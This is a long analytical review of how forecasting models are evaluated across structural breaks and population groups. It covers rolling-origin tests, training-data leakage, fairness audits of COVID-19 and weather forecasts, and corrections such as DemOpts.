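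A rolling-origin test makes forecasts from many successive dates. With 120 months of data, a tester can start at month 60, forecast the next 12 months, move the origin forward by a month and repeat this up to month 108. This gives 49 origins. Suppose a break occurs at month 90:

- The 18 origins up to month 77 show accuracy before the break.
- The next 12 have the break inside their forecast horizon.
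- The last 19 show how quickly the model recovers.

The tester can refit the model at each forecast origin or keep it fixed and update only its input, which takes much less computation. The *SynForecast* experiment showed that the position of the break matters a great deal.

The 49 sets of forecasts cover only one break, so they are weak evidence about the next one. The 9.7 million COVID-19 forecasts cover only a few waves. Testers should therefore report the number of separate episodes as well as the number of forecasts.

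They also need to score a baseline in each regime, because some regimes are harder to forecast than others. The traffic lookup shows that a large error can be unavoidable. In the COVID-19 example, a sophisticated model did worse than a baseline that uses no model.

Some scores barely depend on the model. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested Chronos on daily rainfall. About 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. The usual scaled error was 0.6398, exactly the same as for a forecast of no rain. It was also identical for small and large versions of the model on at least 97% of the test windows. They recommend checking that a score changes when the model does.

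The choice of test data can also change which model looks best. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the models could be made to look like the best by picking four favourable datasets.

### Regimes chosen with hindsight

The traffic and COVID-19 studies both defined regimes by what happened during the forecast period, which forecasters don't know in advance. Grouping scores by outcome can make a forecaster look bad even if it makes the best possible use of the information available.

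Suppose traffic looks identical at 6:45 on 100 mornings, then breaks down on five of them, and no available information shows in advance which five. A correct 90% interval can contain only free-flow speeds. Its coverage on the five breakdowns alone is then zero, although the forecaster made no mistake. This may explain some of the low coverage in traffic transitions. The historical lookup, which draws on what followed similar speeds in the past, also fell short of 90%.

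*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that selecting cases in hindsight can also reverse the ranking of forecasters. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and the extremist always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
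|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the average, 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Very high outcomes are partly luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the best possible forecast is 1.33 too low on average. An extremist who always forecasts 2.5 higher is 1.17 too high on average, and so appears better. If a tester looks only at crises, a forecaster who always predicts a crisis will do well.

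The remedy is to group forecasts by something known when each forecast was made. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping them by the predicted value and comparing each group's average outcome with the prediction. For traffic, the groups could depend on the time of day or the current speed; for an epidemic, on the reproduction number as estimated at the time; and for a policy change, on the number of days since its announcement.

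These groups include cases in which nothing happened, so they will usually differ less from each other. But they show what a user can expect from the model in a given situation. Groups based on outcomes are still useful for studying how a failure developed, but not for choosing a model.

If forecasts are given as probabilities, a tester can emphasise extreme events without discarding the other periods. One such score compares, in every period, the forecast probability of passing a high threshold with whether the threshold was passed. A forecaster who always predicts extremes is then penalised for each false alarm.

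Bishi and colleagues defined the regimes in their traffic audit by calendar and sensor location. They registered five predictions before the main tests and disclosed that they had changed one after seeing early results. Two predictions were wrong, one held only in part, and they did not test the other two.

Fixing the regimes in advance does not guarantee that their boundaries are right. When the researchers divided the sensors in the LargeST-SD dataset into a different number of areas, error at the held-out sensors rose instead of falling. But their results for off-peak hours held under every alternative definition of the peak they tried.

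### Test data that the model has already seen

A pretrained forecaster's training data can overlap with the test data in two ways. In direct leakage, the training data contain the test series itself. In indirect leakage, they contain related series from the same dates. For example, a model trained on German share prices from 2020 has information about that year's American crash.

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never appeared in any model's training or fine-tuning. Dataset names can hide this overlap. "Elecdemand" is part of "Australian Electricity Demand" with every value divided by 1,000. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 137 datasets with the documented training sources of several models and found 132 exposed to the first version of Moirai, 19 to Chronos and 12 to TimesFM 2.0. These counts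 depend on how fully the developers described their data.

The traffic transition study may have this problem, because Moirai's training data include PEMS-BAY, as noted earlier. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), which introduced Moirai, also lists a Los Angeles dataset of 207 sensors and 7,094,304 readings. *LibCity* (2023), which describes a library of traffic data, gives the same counts for METR-LA, so the two are probably the same dataset. The transition study used a later version, Moirai 1.1, whose training data may differ. Prior exposure is one possible reason Moirai had the best uncorrected coverage on both datasets.

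Indirect leakage can help most at a break, as Meyer and colleagues showed with the 2020 stock market crash. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven share indices, and tested it on the S&P 500, which was not in the training data. In one version the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued to December 2020. Up to 1 May 2020, the version with the later data had an average MAE of about 190, against 217 for the other. After that, the two were almost equal, at 108.3 and 108.7. The advantage appeared in eight of ten runs, and the later data made up about 1,600 of more than 205,000 training observations.

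The effect of direct leakage may be small for some models. Yang and colleagues compared American rain gauges in Chronos's training data with nearby gauges outside it, over the same years. They matched 299 of 300 windows to the training files value by value. The gauges in the training data were slightly harder to forecast, and after adjusting for this, they put the largest plausible advantage from leakage at 5–6% of the model's loss.

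That limit applies to one model family and one kind of data. It also doesn't account for indirect leakage, since records from other gauges had already exposed the model to the same storms. When the researchers planted copies of series in the training data, a medium-sized Chronos model needed about 20 exposures to a series before its forecasts of that series noticeably improved. They estimate that its original training included each day of a gauge's record about once. TimesFM also improved on series when its training data contained only near-copies or blends of them, so indirect leakage is a greater concern for that model.

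The safest check is to test only on data recorded after training ended. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for each model, and Meyer and colleagues argue that the test period should begin after the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

Newer data may be easier or harder to forecast for other reasons. In the rainfall study, windows from June 2024 onward were easier to forecast than those from 2010–14, and the difference was about twice the gap the researchers were trying to measure. The tester therefore has to score a baseline on the same new data. A few months of new data may also contain no break at all. Meyer and colleagues suggest synthetic data as another option, which would let the tester place breaks at chosen dates, but the results would then depend on how realistic those breaks are.

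## Whose forecasts are less accurate, and does the gap change with conditions?

Averaging errors over places can hide failures as easily as averaging them over time. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) call a forecasting system fair if its errors have the same distribution in every population group, a condition called error parity. A system can fail this test by being less accurate for one group, or by forecasting too high for one group and too low for another.

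### Why errors differ between groups

One cause is that forecasters have less data about some groups. A model fitted to everyone mostly reflects the majority's pattern. Suppose next week's cases average 1.2 times this week's in 90 counties and 0.8 times in ten others. If the counties have similar case numbers, a single model estimates a ratio of 1.16, which is 0.04 too low for the 90 counties and 0.36 too high for the ten.

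The recorded outcomes can also be incomplete. In *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting*, Tsai, Arik and colleagues (2022) point out that Black and Hispanic communities in the United States had much less access to COVID-19 tests than White ones. They therefore appeared to have fewer cases, and models could underestimate their future cases too.

Forecast errors do not reveal undercounting and can even hide it. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 infections, and tests find 500 in one and 200 in the other. A forecast of recorded cases that is 20% too high misses by 100 in the first town and by 40 in the second, so forecasts look more accurate in the town with less testing. If that town later gets more tests, its recorded cases will jump even though infections have not changed, and a model fitted to the old records will face a location shift.

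Small populations are harder to forecast because chance has a larger relative effect. If infections occur independently and a county of 10,000 people averages 20 cases a week, the actual number typically differs from 20 by about 4.5, or 22%, even if the forecaster knows the true average. A county of one million with the same infection rate averages 2,000 cases, and the typical difference is about 45, or 2%.

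A structural break may also affect some groups earlier or more strongly than others. Older Americans received COVID-19 vaccines first, so deaths at first fell more among them than among younger people. Totals can hide such differences. Tsai and colleagues note that in June 2020, falling cases in New York pulled down the national figure while cases grew exponentially in Florida and Arizona.

Forecasters also learn about a break sooner in some places than in others. If one region's data arrive after one month and another's after four, the second region gets three more months of errors from an outdated model, even if forecasts for the two regions were equally accurate before the break.

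### The audit of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) examined the Hub's weekly case forecasts for 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022. They attribute the forecasts to 36 teams, but lead author Abrar's doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven Decision-Making for Societal Systems* (2026), lists them as 36 models, including five versions of a Columbia University model, four of the Hub's combined forecasts and its naive baseline.

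The Hub had no separate forecasts by race, so the researchers compared counties with different populations:

1. They averaged each forecast's pinball loss over seven quantiles, from 0.025 to 0.975, and divided it by the county's population.
2. They discarded the largest 1% of the losses and took the square root of the rest.
3. They fitted a regression of this root loss on the Hispanic, Black and Asian shares of each county's population, with White residents as the reference group.
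4. They fitted a second regression that replaced these shares with the county's level of urbanisation.

The first regression has the form:

log(average root loss) = a + b1 × Hispanic share + b2 × Black share + b3 × Asian share + controls

The controls include the state, the share of residents aged 65 or over, some health conditions, the phase of the epidemic, the forecast horizon and the type of model. The next table gives the published results, followed by two calculations from them. One squares the published ratios to approximate the change in the loss itself. The other gives the change in the loss for a ten-percentage-point difference in a group's share, assuming the researchers coded shares from 0 to 1.

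| County characteristic | Root loss, as published | Loss | Loss, per ten points of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share | +21.6% | +48% | +4.0% |
| Black share | −2.4% | −5% | −0.5% |
| Asian share | −48.5% | −73% | −12% |
| Small or medium metropolitan area | +2.7% | +5% | |
| Small towns and rural areas | +6.5% | +13% | |

The last two rows compare counties with large metropolitan areas. Forecasting four weeks ahead instead of one raised the root loss by 30%, a far larger effect than that of the usual differences in population between counties.

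### What the percentages mean

Abrar and colleagues' claim that errors rose by 21.6% for every one-point increase in a county's Hispanic share cannot be right. A county with a Hispanic share ten points higher would then have about seven times the root loss and 50 times the loss, but in the dissertation the 99th percentile of the losses is only 7.5 times the median.

Their standard errors also suggest that they coded the shares from 0 to 1. The standard error is about 0.003 for the Hispanic share and about 0.0001 for a county's obesity rate, which is measured in percentage points. Hispanic shares vary more between counties than obesity rates do, so the Hispanic share should have the smaller standard error per percentage point. It does if the 0.003 is for a change from 0 to 1, since that equals 0.00003 per percentage point.

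With this coding, the 21.6% compares a county with only White residents to one with only Hispanic residents. The Asian result is an even larger extrapolation, because the median county is 0.7% Asian and only a third of counties are more than 1% Asian.

The paper reports every result in this table as highly significant, but its method treats all 1,526,869 observations as independent. Each county has about 498 observations, many of them forecasts of the same wave by different models. If all of a county's observations carried the same information, the standard errors would be about 22 times larger. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error, which needs to be about 2 for significance at the 5% level, would then fall from 64 to 2.9 for the Hispanic share, from 60 to 2.7 for small towns and rural areas, from 45 to 2.0 for the Asian share and from 6.9 to 0.3 for the Black share. The true ratios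 are probably in between, although correlation between neighbouring counties would lower them further.

Dropping the largest 1% of losses may have removed real forecast errors from the start of a wave, which are among the errors that matter most after a break. Some of the dropped values were probably faulty forecasts or sudden corrections to the case counts, since the largest loss was about 350 times the 99th percentile. Abrar reports that the main results hardly changed when he also removed 87,047 observations with a strong influence on the regression.

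Each regression also leaves out the characteristic studied in the other. Neither controls directly for population size, although random variation makes the loss per resident larger in small counties. Asian Americans live mostly in and around large cities, so the low errors in counties with larger Asian populations may partly reflect those counties' size.

Higher infection rates could produce the Hispanic gap even if forecasts were equally accurate in percentage terms. If forecasts miss by 20% everywhere, the loss per resident rises in proportion to recorded cases per resident, so a 48% higher case rate would produce a 48% higher loss. Tsai and colleagues report that Black, Hispanic and Indigenous communities had much higher rates of COVID-19 than others. Lopez and colleagues adjusted for case counts when they compared the Hub's accuracy across phases, but the county audit did not.

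The audit also suggests that the models did not create most of the Hispanic gap. The gap in root loss was 28.1% for the Hub's naive baseline, which involves no training, and between 18.3% and 23.5% for the other types of model. Reported cases in these counties were therefore harder to forecast even without a trained model.

These results don't show that forecasts were worse for Hispanic people as individuals. A county forecast is a single number for all residents, so the extra error could come from cases among any of them.

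The audit leaves out American Indian and Alaska Native residents because they make up less than 1% of the population in 79% of counties. But their average share is 2.0%, compared with 1.5% for Asian residents, whom the audit includes. American Indian and Alaska Native residents may also have the least reliable records. Abrar and colleagues cite a CDC estimate that death certificates undercount their deaths by 33%, compared with 3% for Hispanic people.

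### How the gaps changed during the epidemic

Abrar and colleagues split the period into seven phases at the low points between waves of cases. The table shows the gap in root loss for each phase. The first three columns of figures compare a county made up entirely of the named group with an all-White county, and the last compares small-town and rural counties with large metropolitan areas.

| Phase | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Small-town and rural |
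|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2020 | +113.0% | +101.8% | −86.3% | +11.6% |
| September 2020–March 2021 | −6.7% | +36.6% | −71.3% | +11.3% |
| March–June 2021 | −16.3% | +10.8% | +20.1% | −4.2% |
| June–November 2021 (Delta) | +15.2% | +15.6% | −88.9% | +12.4% |
| November 2021–March 2022 (Omicron) | −42.5% | −8.2% | −13.6% | +2.1% |
| March–June 2022 | −20.1% | −0.3% | +387.1% | −8.5% |
| June–October 2022 | +12.7% | +12.0% | −55.3% | +12.0% |

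The gaps for Black and Hispanic populations were largest in the first phase. A ten-point higher population share was associated with a root loss 7.9% higher for Black populations and 7.3% higher for Hispanic ones, which corresponds to a loss 15–16% higher. The 387% for Asian populations corresponds to a root loss only about 6.5% higher in a county that is 5% Asian than in one that is 1% Asian.

The researchers suggest that unequal access to tests, inconsistent reporting and a lack of past data explain the large early gaps. Geography may also have contributed in the first phase. The regression allows each state a different level of error, but keeps the differences between states the same in every phase. In summer 2020, cases surged in Southern and Southwestern states, where many Black and Hispanic Americans live, so the regression would attribute some of the error from those surges to the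 racial and ethnic make-up of the population. The audit excludes Florida, whose health data were incomplete, but includes the other states in those regions.

In the researchers' own figures for the Omicron phase, forecasts had smaller errors for Black and Hispanic populations than for White ones, and the rural gap had almost disappeared. This does not fit their discussion, which associates larger gaps for minority groups and rural areas with three phases that contained peaks in cases, including Omicron. A new variant that no forecaster expected can make errors large everywhere, which reduces the relative gap.

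The results by horizon fit the same explanation. The Hispanic gap fell from 29.8% for one-week forecasts to 16.8% for four-week forecasts, and the rural gap fell from 13.3% to 2.0%. At longer horizons, all forecasts are more likely to miss a change in the epidemic's direction, and this shared error outweighs local differences in data or noise.

The set of models also changed, for example when LNQ-ens1 dropped out in mid-2021, so some of the change between phases may reflect which models remained. Each phase covers a whole wave, so the averages combine weeks of rising cases with weeks of falling cases.

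### Other measures, other gaps

Gursoy and Kakadiaris evaluated the 2021 forecasts using signed percentage errors. They labelled a county White if its non-Hispanic White share was above the national figure of just under 60%, and compared 2,494 such counties with 648 others. For each of four models and the Hub's ensemble, the difference in error distribution between the two groups was statistically significant.

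The differences between the White counties and the others were mostly small. The ensemble underestimated cases by 10% on average in the White counties and 6% in the others, and the standard deviation of its errors was 33% in the White counties and 36% in the others. The difference in standard deviation was much larger for a Johns Hopkins model, at 59% in the White counties and 112% in the others.

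The researchers' data selection may have contributed to the underestimates. They removed county-weeks with fewer than 100 new cases to avoid extreme percentages. A county that averages 80 cases a week and always receives a forecast of 80 would therefore enter the data only in weeks with at least 100 cases, when the forecast is at least 20% too low. Small counties would be affected most. The forecaster's dilemma arises from the same problem of selecting data by outcome.

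Tsai and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, checked the forecasting model that Google built with Harvard. They divided counties into four equal groups separately by age, sex, income, race and population density, and found no major differences in percentage error. Measures differ slightly between studies, so this result does not contradict a gap found under another measure.

### Phone-location data

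Many COVID-19 models used data on people's movements, mostly from smartphones. These data under-represent some groups, including older people and Black Americans. Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2023), in *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, tested whether this leads to unequal errors. They used case numbers and phone data from April to December 2020 to build a linear regression and a time series model for each of 3,036 counties, and forecast cases one and seven days ahead.

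Both the regression and the time series model had larger percentage errors in poorer, more rural and older counties, but the links were weak. For one-day forecasts, the rank correlation between error and rurality was 0.21 for the regression and 0.20 for the time series model, so rurality accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranking of counties by error. The correlation between error and income was −0.13 for both.

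The correlations also changed over the year. For the regression's one-day forecasts, the correlation between error and education weakened from −0.25 in April to −0.06 in December. The correlation with rurality rose from 0.17 in April to 0.29 in November, then fell to 0.14 in December. Erfani and Frias-Martinez write that the correlations were stronger early in the pandemic, which is true for income and education but not for rurality or age.

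The researchers blame the phone data for part of the unequal errors, since both types of model showed the same pattern. But both models also used the same case records, and the researchers did not run a version without phone data. Rural counties would also have larger percentage errors even with perfect phone data, because they have fewer cases. A forecast of 4 cases when there are 2 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 202 when there are 200 has an error of 1%.

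In the Forecast Hub audit, by contrast, the gaps were smaller for models that used mobility data. The Hispanic gap in root loss was 31.2% for models without mobility data and 18.5% for models with it, and the rural gap was 8.8% and 5.8%. This comparison is not controlled either, because the models differ in many other ways. Five of the 19 models that used mobility data are versions of the Columbia model, which used census data rather than phone data.

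Abrar's dissertation tests more directly whether mobility data cause the gaps, by comparing forecasts for the same counties with and without the data. In its two regression models, characteristics such as age, income, race and rurality explained at most 3% of the differences between counties in how much the data helped. Mobility data are therefore unlikely to be a major cause of the gaps, at least in simple models.

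### Weather forecasts in poorer countries

Gaps between countries can be much larger. In *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, Linsenmeier and Shrader found that week-ahead temperature forecasts for rich countries are, on average, more accurate than day-ahead forecasts for poor ones. Forecasts have improved steadily since 1985, but the gap has persisted.

They attribute the gap partly to weather being harder to predict in some regions, and partly to poorer countries having fewer weather stations and weather balloons, which also report less often. A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, so missing observations have the same effect as a mismeasured forecast origin. New equipment could remove only the part of the gap that comes from missing data. The World Meteorological Organization's *Closing data gaps improves global forecasts* describes experiments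 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that estimate how much additional stations would improve forecasts, both locally and worldwide.

AI weather models can improve average accuracy while widening the gap between regions. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, is more accurate overall than the centre's physics-based model, but *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact* (2026) cites evidence that the improvements were larger in richer and more densely populated regions.

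*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) scored the 2020 forecasts of six AI weather models separately for 231 countries and territories, for regions of the world and for four income groups. Every model's accuracy differed between countries, between regions and between income groups. However, the study measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which depends on how much the weather varies. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees in one country and 1 degree in another, an error of 2 degrees is much better than forecasting the average in the first country and much worse in the second.

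They also scored the forecasts against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a weather model. Where observations are scarce, ERA5 relies more on its model, so the measured errors there are uncertain, for much the same reason as errors in counties with little COVID-19 testing.

According to *FuXi Weather* (2024), ECMWF's standard forecasts for central Africa were useful for only about two days ahead, while those from the AI system FuXi Weather were useful for all ten days tested. The test covered a year from July 2023. The developers counted forecasts as useful if the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather was at least 0.6.

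The other system, Global MetNet, forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead without needing ground radar, which is scarce in poorer countries. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) reports that the system was at least as accurate in the Global South as ECMWF's standard model was in the Global North, at most forecast horizons and rainfall rates. Global MetNet's developers describe this as closing the gap under some conditions, but this compares a new system in one region with an older one in another, and users in the North can also adopt the new system.

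None of these weather or COVID-19 studies measures the gap between groups just before and just after a break with a known date. The phases of the Forecast Hub audit come closest, but they are too long to show what happened when Delta or Omicron arrived. A researcher would need the same forecasters on both sides of the break and a naive forecast for each group, to tell whether a group's forecasts are worse because the model is worse or because the group is harder to forecast. One possible case is Africa, where ground-based weather observations fell by half between 2015 and 2020, according to Brookings' *It's critical that we invest in better global weather and climate observations*. Researchers could compare the change in forecast accuracy there with the change in regions that kept their stations.

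## What do unequal errors do to decisions, and can they be corrected?

A gap in forecast accuracy between groups harms people when planners use the forecasts to divide a scarce resource. *Prejudiced Futures?* (Bagattini and Shao, 2025) gives the example of electricity. Low-income households may use power differently and appear less often in the data, so a model can forecast too little demand for their areas. Planners may then give those areas too little capacity. The paper does not measure such a case, but a small example shows how the harm can arise.

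### Sharing hospital beds

Districts A and B each need 100 hospital beds, and a health authority divides the available beds in proportion to forecast need. A new variant then doubles the need in B to 200. The authority has 300 beds, exactly enough for both districts. Its forecast for A is still correct, but its forecast for B lags.

| Forecast for B | Beds for A | Beds for B | Shortfall in B |
|---|---|---|---|
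| 100 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| 150 | 120 | 180 | 20 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

The beds that B lacks are standing empty in A. How the beds are divided depends only on the ratio of the two forecasts. If the authority forecast 50 beds for A and 100 for B, both forecasts would be half the true need, but it would still correctly give A 100 of the 300 beds and B 200.

Bias does more harm than noise. Suppose two forecasts for B both have an MAE of 50. One is always 150, so B is 20 beds short every day. The other is 150 or 250 with equal probability, so its errors average zero. When it is 250, A gets 86 beds and is 14 short. The average shortfall is 17 beds, only slightly below 20, but it falls on each district half the time. Averaging forecasts reduces noise but not bias. With the average of four independent noisy forecasts, the expected shortfall falls to about 6 beds. The average of four biased forecasts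 is still 150, so B is still 20 beds short.

Forecasting too low and forecasting too high have different costs, especially if the authority can buy beds instead of dividing a fixed number. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard result that if a bed costs C and a patient without one costs L, the authority should provide the quantile of need at level 1 − C/L. There, the cost of one more bed equals L times the probability that someone will need it. If C is 1 and L is 10, that is the 0.9 quantile. Compared with perfect foresight, 50 beds too few then cost 50 × (10 − 1) = 450, while 50 too many cost 50. Pinball loss at the 0.9 quantile penalizes low and high forecasts in the same nine-to-one ratio.

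### Dividing supplies during the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues tested how well real forecasts would have guided the division of a fixed supply. They took two-week forecasts of US hospital admissions made between November 2021 and February 2022 and used them to divide a hypothetical 15,000 units of a medical resource among the 50 states and Washington, DC. Their rule gave every state the same forecast probability of having enough. They scored each division by its avoidable unmet need, which is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have prevented.

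| Method | Avoidable unmet need | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 464 | None |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Naive forecast | 594 | 93 |

Both scores are averages over 13 weeks, and lower is better. Dividing the supply with the ensemble's forecasts worked better than dividing it by population, which requires no forecast. No individual model's forecasts did better than population, not even those from JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, which had the best interval score.

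In forecasts for 3 January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score of ten models but led to the third-worst division of the supply, with too much going to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they led to the best division because the ratios between states were more accurate. The exercise is hypothetical and covers one wave, so the ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere.

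### Equal predictions, unequal outcomes

An authority could add a fairness rule to its allocation, but when deciding, it can apply the rule only to predictions. *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) tested whether a rule that holds for the predictions also holds for the outcomes.

In Osei's simulations, a program gives each person between 0 and 1 unit of funding, and has enough to give 30% of the population a full unit. It maximises total predicted benefit while keeping predicted benefit per head equal across two groups. This is a form of demographic parity, which requires groups to receive equally regardless of other differences. The true value of funding a person averages 2.0 in the larger group and 1.4 in the smaller. Each prediction equals the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ.

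The predicted benefits were always equal, but the actual ones were not. The gap in actual benefit per head grew with the noise and levelled off, roughly following this curve:

gap = 0.1545 × (1 − e^(−σ/3.90))

The program chooses people with high predictions, some of which are high only because of noise. To reach the same predicted benefit, the program has to fund a larger share of the group with lower values, so that group's predicted benefit per member is overestimated by more. If the predictions were pure noise, the program would fund about 30% of each group and the gap would be 0.3 × (2.0 − 1.4) = 0.18, which is why the gap levels off.

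At σ = 0.5, the gap stayed between 0.013 and 0.016 as the population grew from 500 to 8,000. Osei concludes that more data does not remove the gap, but the simulation varied the number of people in the allocation and held accuracy fixed. More training data could still shrink the gap by improving the predictions.

Osei then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2018 US Census data to predict each person's income without using race. The program had to give White and Black respondents equal predicted benefits. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

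| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in actual benefit without the rule | $19,112 | $16,357 |
| Gap in actual benefit with the rule | $6,577 | $5,846 |
| Share of the gap remaining | 34.4% | 35.7% |

About a third of the gap remained, and nobody could have seen it from the predictions. The task is artificial because it treats a person's income as the benefit of funding them. Osei reports that the prediction errors averaged close to zero over all respondents, but does not report the average for each group. If the predictions were too high for Black respondents, part of the remaining gap came from bias rather than noise.

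The study covers only estimation error, in which predictions scatter around the true values. Osei leaves distribution shift for later work and calls it the most consequential extension. A break can make benefits unequal even without noise. For example, if two people each have a predicted value of 10 and share one unit of funding, each gets half, for a predicted benefit of 5. If a break has already lowered one person's true value to 6, the actual benefits are 5 and 3. This gap lasts until the predictions reflect the change.

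### Fairness goals for forecasts

One fairness goal for forecasts is error parity, which Abrar and colleagues used in their audit. Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2022), in *Fairness in Forecasting of Observations of Linear Dynamical Systems*, propose two other goals:

- Subgroup fairness: choose the forecasts that make the average loss of the worst-served group as small as possible.
- Instantaneous fairness: choose the forecasts that make the largest loss, for any group at any moment, as small as possible.

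Zhou and colleagues describe both goals as equalising losses, but their formulas only reduce the largest one.

A break violates instantaneous fairness first. Suppose weekly errors in two districts vary slightly around 10 for 50 weeks, and then a break raises one district's errors to 50. An authority that allows no error above 20 would see a violation in the first week after the break. If it tests error parity on the whole record with a rank test at the 5% level, it would need about 13 weeks of new errors to detect a violation. If it requires each district's average error to stay below 20, it would need 17. A shorter record would speed up the last two checks. Instantaneous fairness is also the easiest to violate by accident, because one faulty figure is enough.

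A break that raises errors equally in both districts does not violate error parity, although both districts get worse forecasts. Bagattini and Shao recommend using several measures and repeating the checks over time.

### Correcting the data before training

Tests missed many COVID-19 infections. *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods* (Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of blood samples which estimated that infections in 2020 were 3 to 10 times the reported number, depending on the period. The paper examines two ways to correct county case counts before training a model.

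One method estimates the trend in infections from both cases and deaths. The other estimates the number of infections from deaths, using the fatality rate in South Korea, where testing was more widely available, and adjusting for age. If 30 people die, the benchmark fatality rate is 1.5% and an older population raises the risk of death by a factor of 1.25, the estimate is 30 / (0.015 × 1.25) = 1,600 infections.

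The researchers trained simple regressions on the original and corrected counts. They tested whether errors in counties with mostly Black, Hispanic, Asian or non-White residents differed significantly from errors in White counties. The table counts the results across several forecast horizons and two ways of classifying counties.

| Effect of the correction | Cases and deaths | Deaths only |
|---|---|---|
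| A significant gap disappeared | 9 | 1 |
| A significant gap appeared | 4 | 5 |
| The gap was significant before and after | 8 | 10 |
| The gap was never significant | 3 | 20 |

The method that used cases and deaths did better, but these comparisons overlap and some groups contain only a few counties. All nine times it removed a gap, errors had originally been smaller in the minority counties than in the White ones. Smolyak and colleagues also scored the corrected models against corrected counts, because nobody knows the true number of infections. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were closer to the truth.

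### Penalising unequal errors during training

DemOpts, short for Demographic Optimization, changes the training instead of the data. Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, applied it to a transformer that forecast county cases up to 50 days ahead. An earlier preprint, *DemOpts* (2024), sets out the training loop:

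1. Forecast cases for a batch of counties and calculate the pinball losses.
2. Regress these losses on the racial and ethnic shares of each county's population.
3. For every share with a statistically significant coefficient, increase the county's loss by the coefficient's absolute value × the share × the loss.
4. Update the model to reduce the enlarged loss, then repeat with the next batch.

If a group's coefficient is 0.5 and the group makes up 40% of a county, the county's loss rises by 20%. The 2026 version counts a coefficient as significant at the 0.5% level. The formula ignores the coefficient's sign, so it adds a penalty whether a group's errors are unusually large or unusually small.

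Awasthi and colleagues trained the model on 207 days of data from 2020 and tested it on the next 49, ending in November. They classified each county by its largest racial or ethnic group. The table shows the average pinball loss per 1,000 residents.

| Largest group | Counties | Ordinary training | DemOpts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6 | 0.48 | 1.74 | 261% |
| Black | 127 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 69% |
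| Hispanic | 126 | 2.78 | 3.60 | 29% |
| White | 2,825 | 2.55 | 3.19 | 25% |

DemOpts removed the significant differences in error between Asian counties and both White and Hispanic ones. The researchers measured how far the ratio of each group's loss to the White counties' loss was from 1. This distance fell from 0.811 to 0.454 for Asian counties and from 0.764 to 0.681 for Black ones, but rose from 0.093 to 0.12 for Hispanic ones. The reductions are 44% and 11%, although the article's text gives them as 69% and 23%.

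Forecasts got worse for all four groups, and the average loss over all counties rose by about a quarter. The gaps narrowed because the best forecasts worsened most.

### Objections to equal errors

Making forecasts worse for Black and Asian counties does not help anyone in Hispanic or White counties. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between fairness and accuracy and call the increase in loss slight, but a 25% increase could matter a great deal to a hospital. The result would not count as an improvement under subgroup fairness, because the loss of the worst-served group rose from 2.78 to 3.60. Smolyak and colleagues likewise ask whether a gap is as serious when the minority counties have the smaller errors.

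The original errors may have been small only because tests missed many cases in those counties. That would be a reason to distrust the low errors, but making forecasts of recorded cases less accurate does not bring them closer to the number of infections.

A correction can also outlast the conditions it was designed for. In the bed example, the authority could add 100 to B's lagging forecast and divide the 300 beds correctly. If the need in B then falls back to 100 and the authority keeps only 200 beds, the same correction gives A 67 beds, 33 too few. The DemOpts test did not cover such a change, because its test period directly followed the training period and ended before Delta and Omicron.

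Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse a related problem for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a rule flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both groups. If 20% of each group is sick, it flags 24% of each. If sickness in one group rises to 50%, it flags 45% of that group. Demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates across groups, then fails even though the rule has not changed. Equalised odds still holds because it only requires the 80% and 10% rates to be the same in both groups. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful rule generally cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift.

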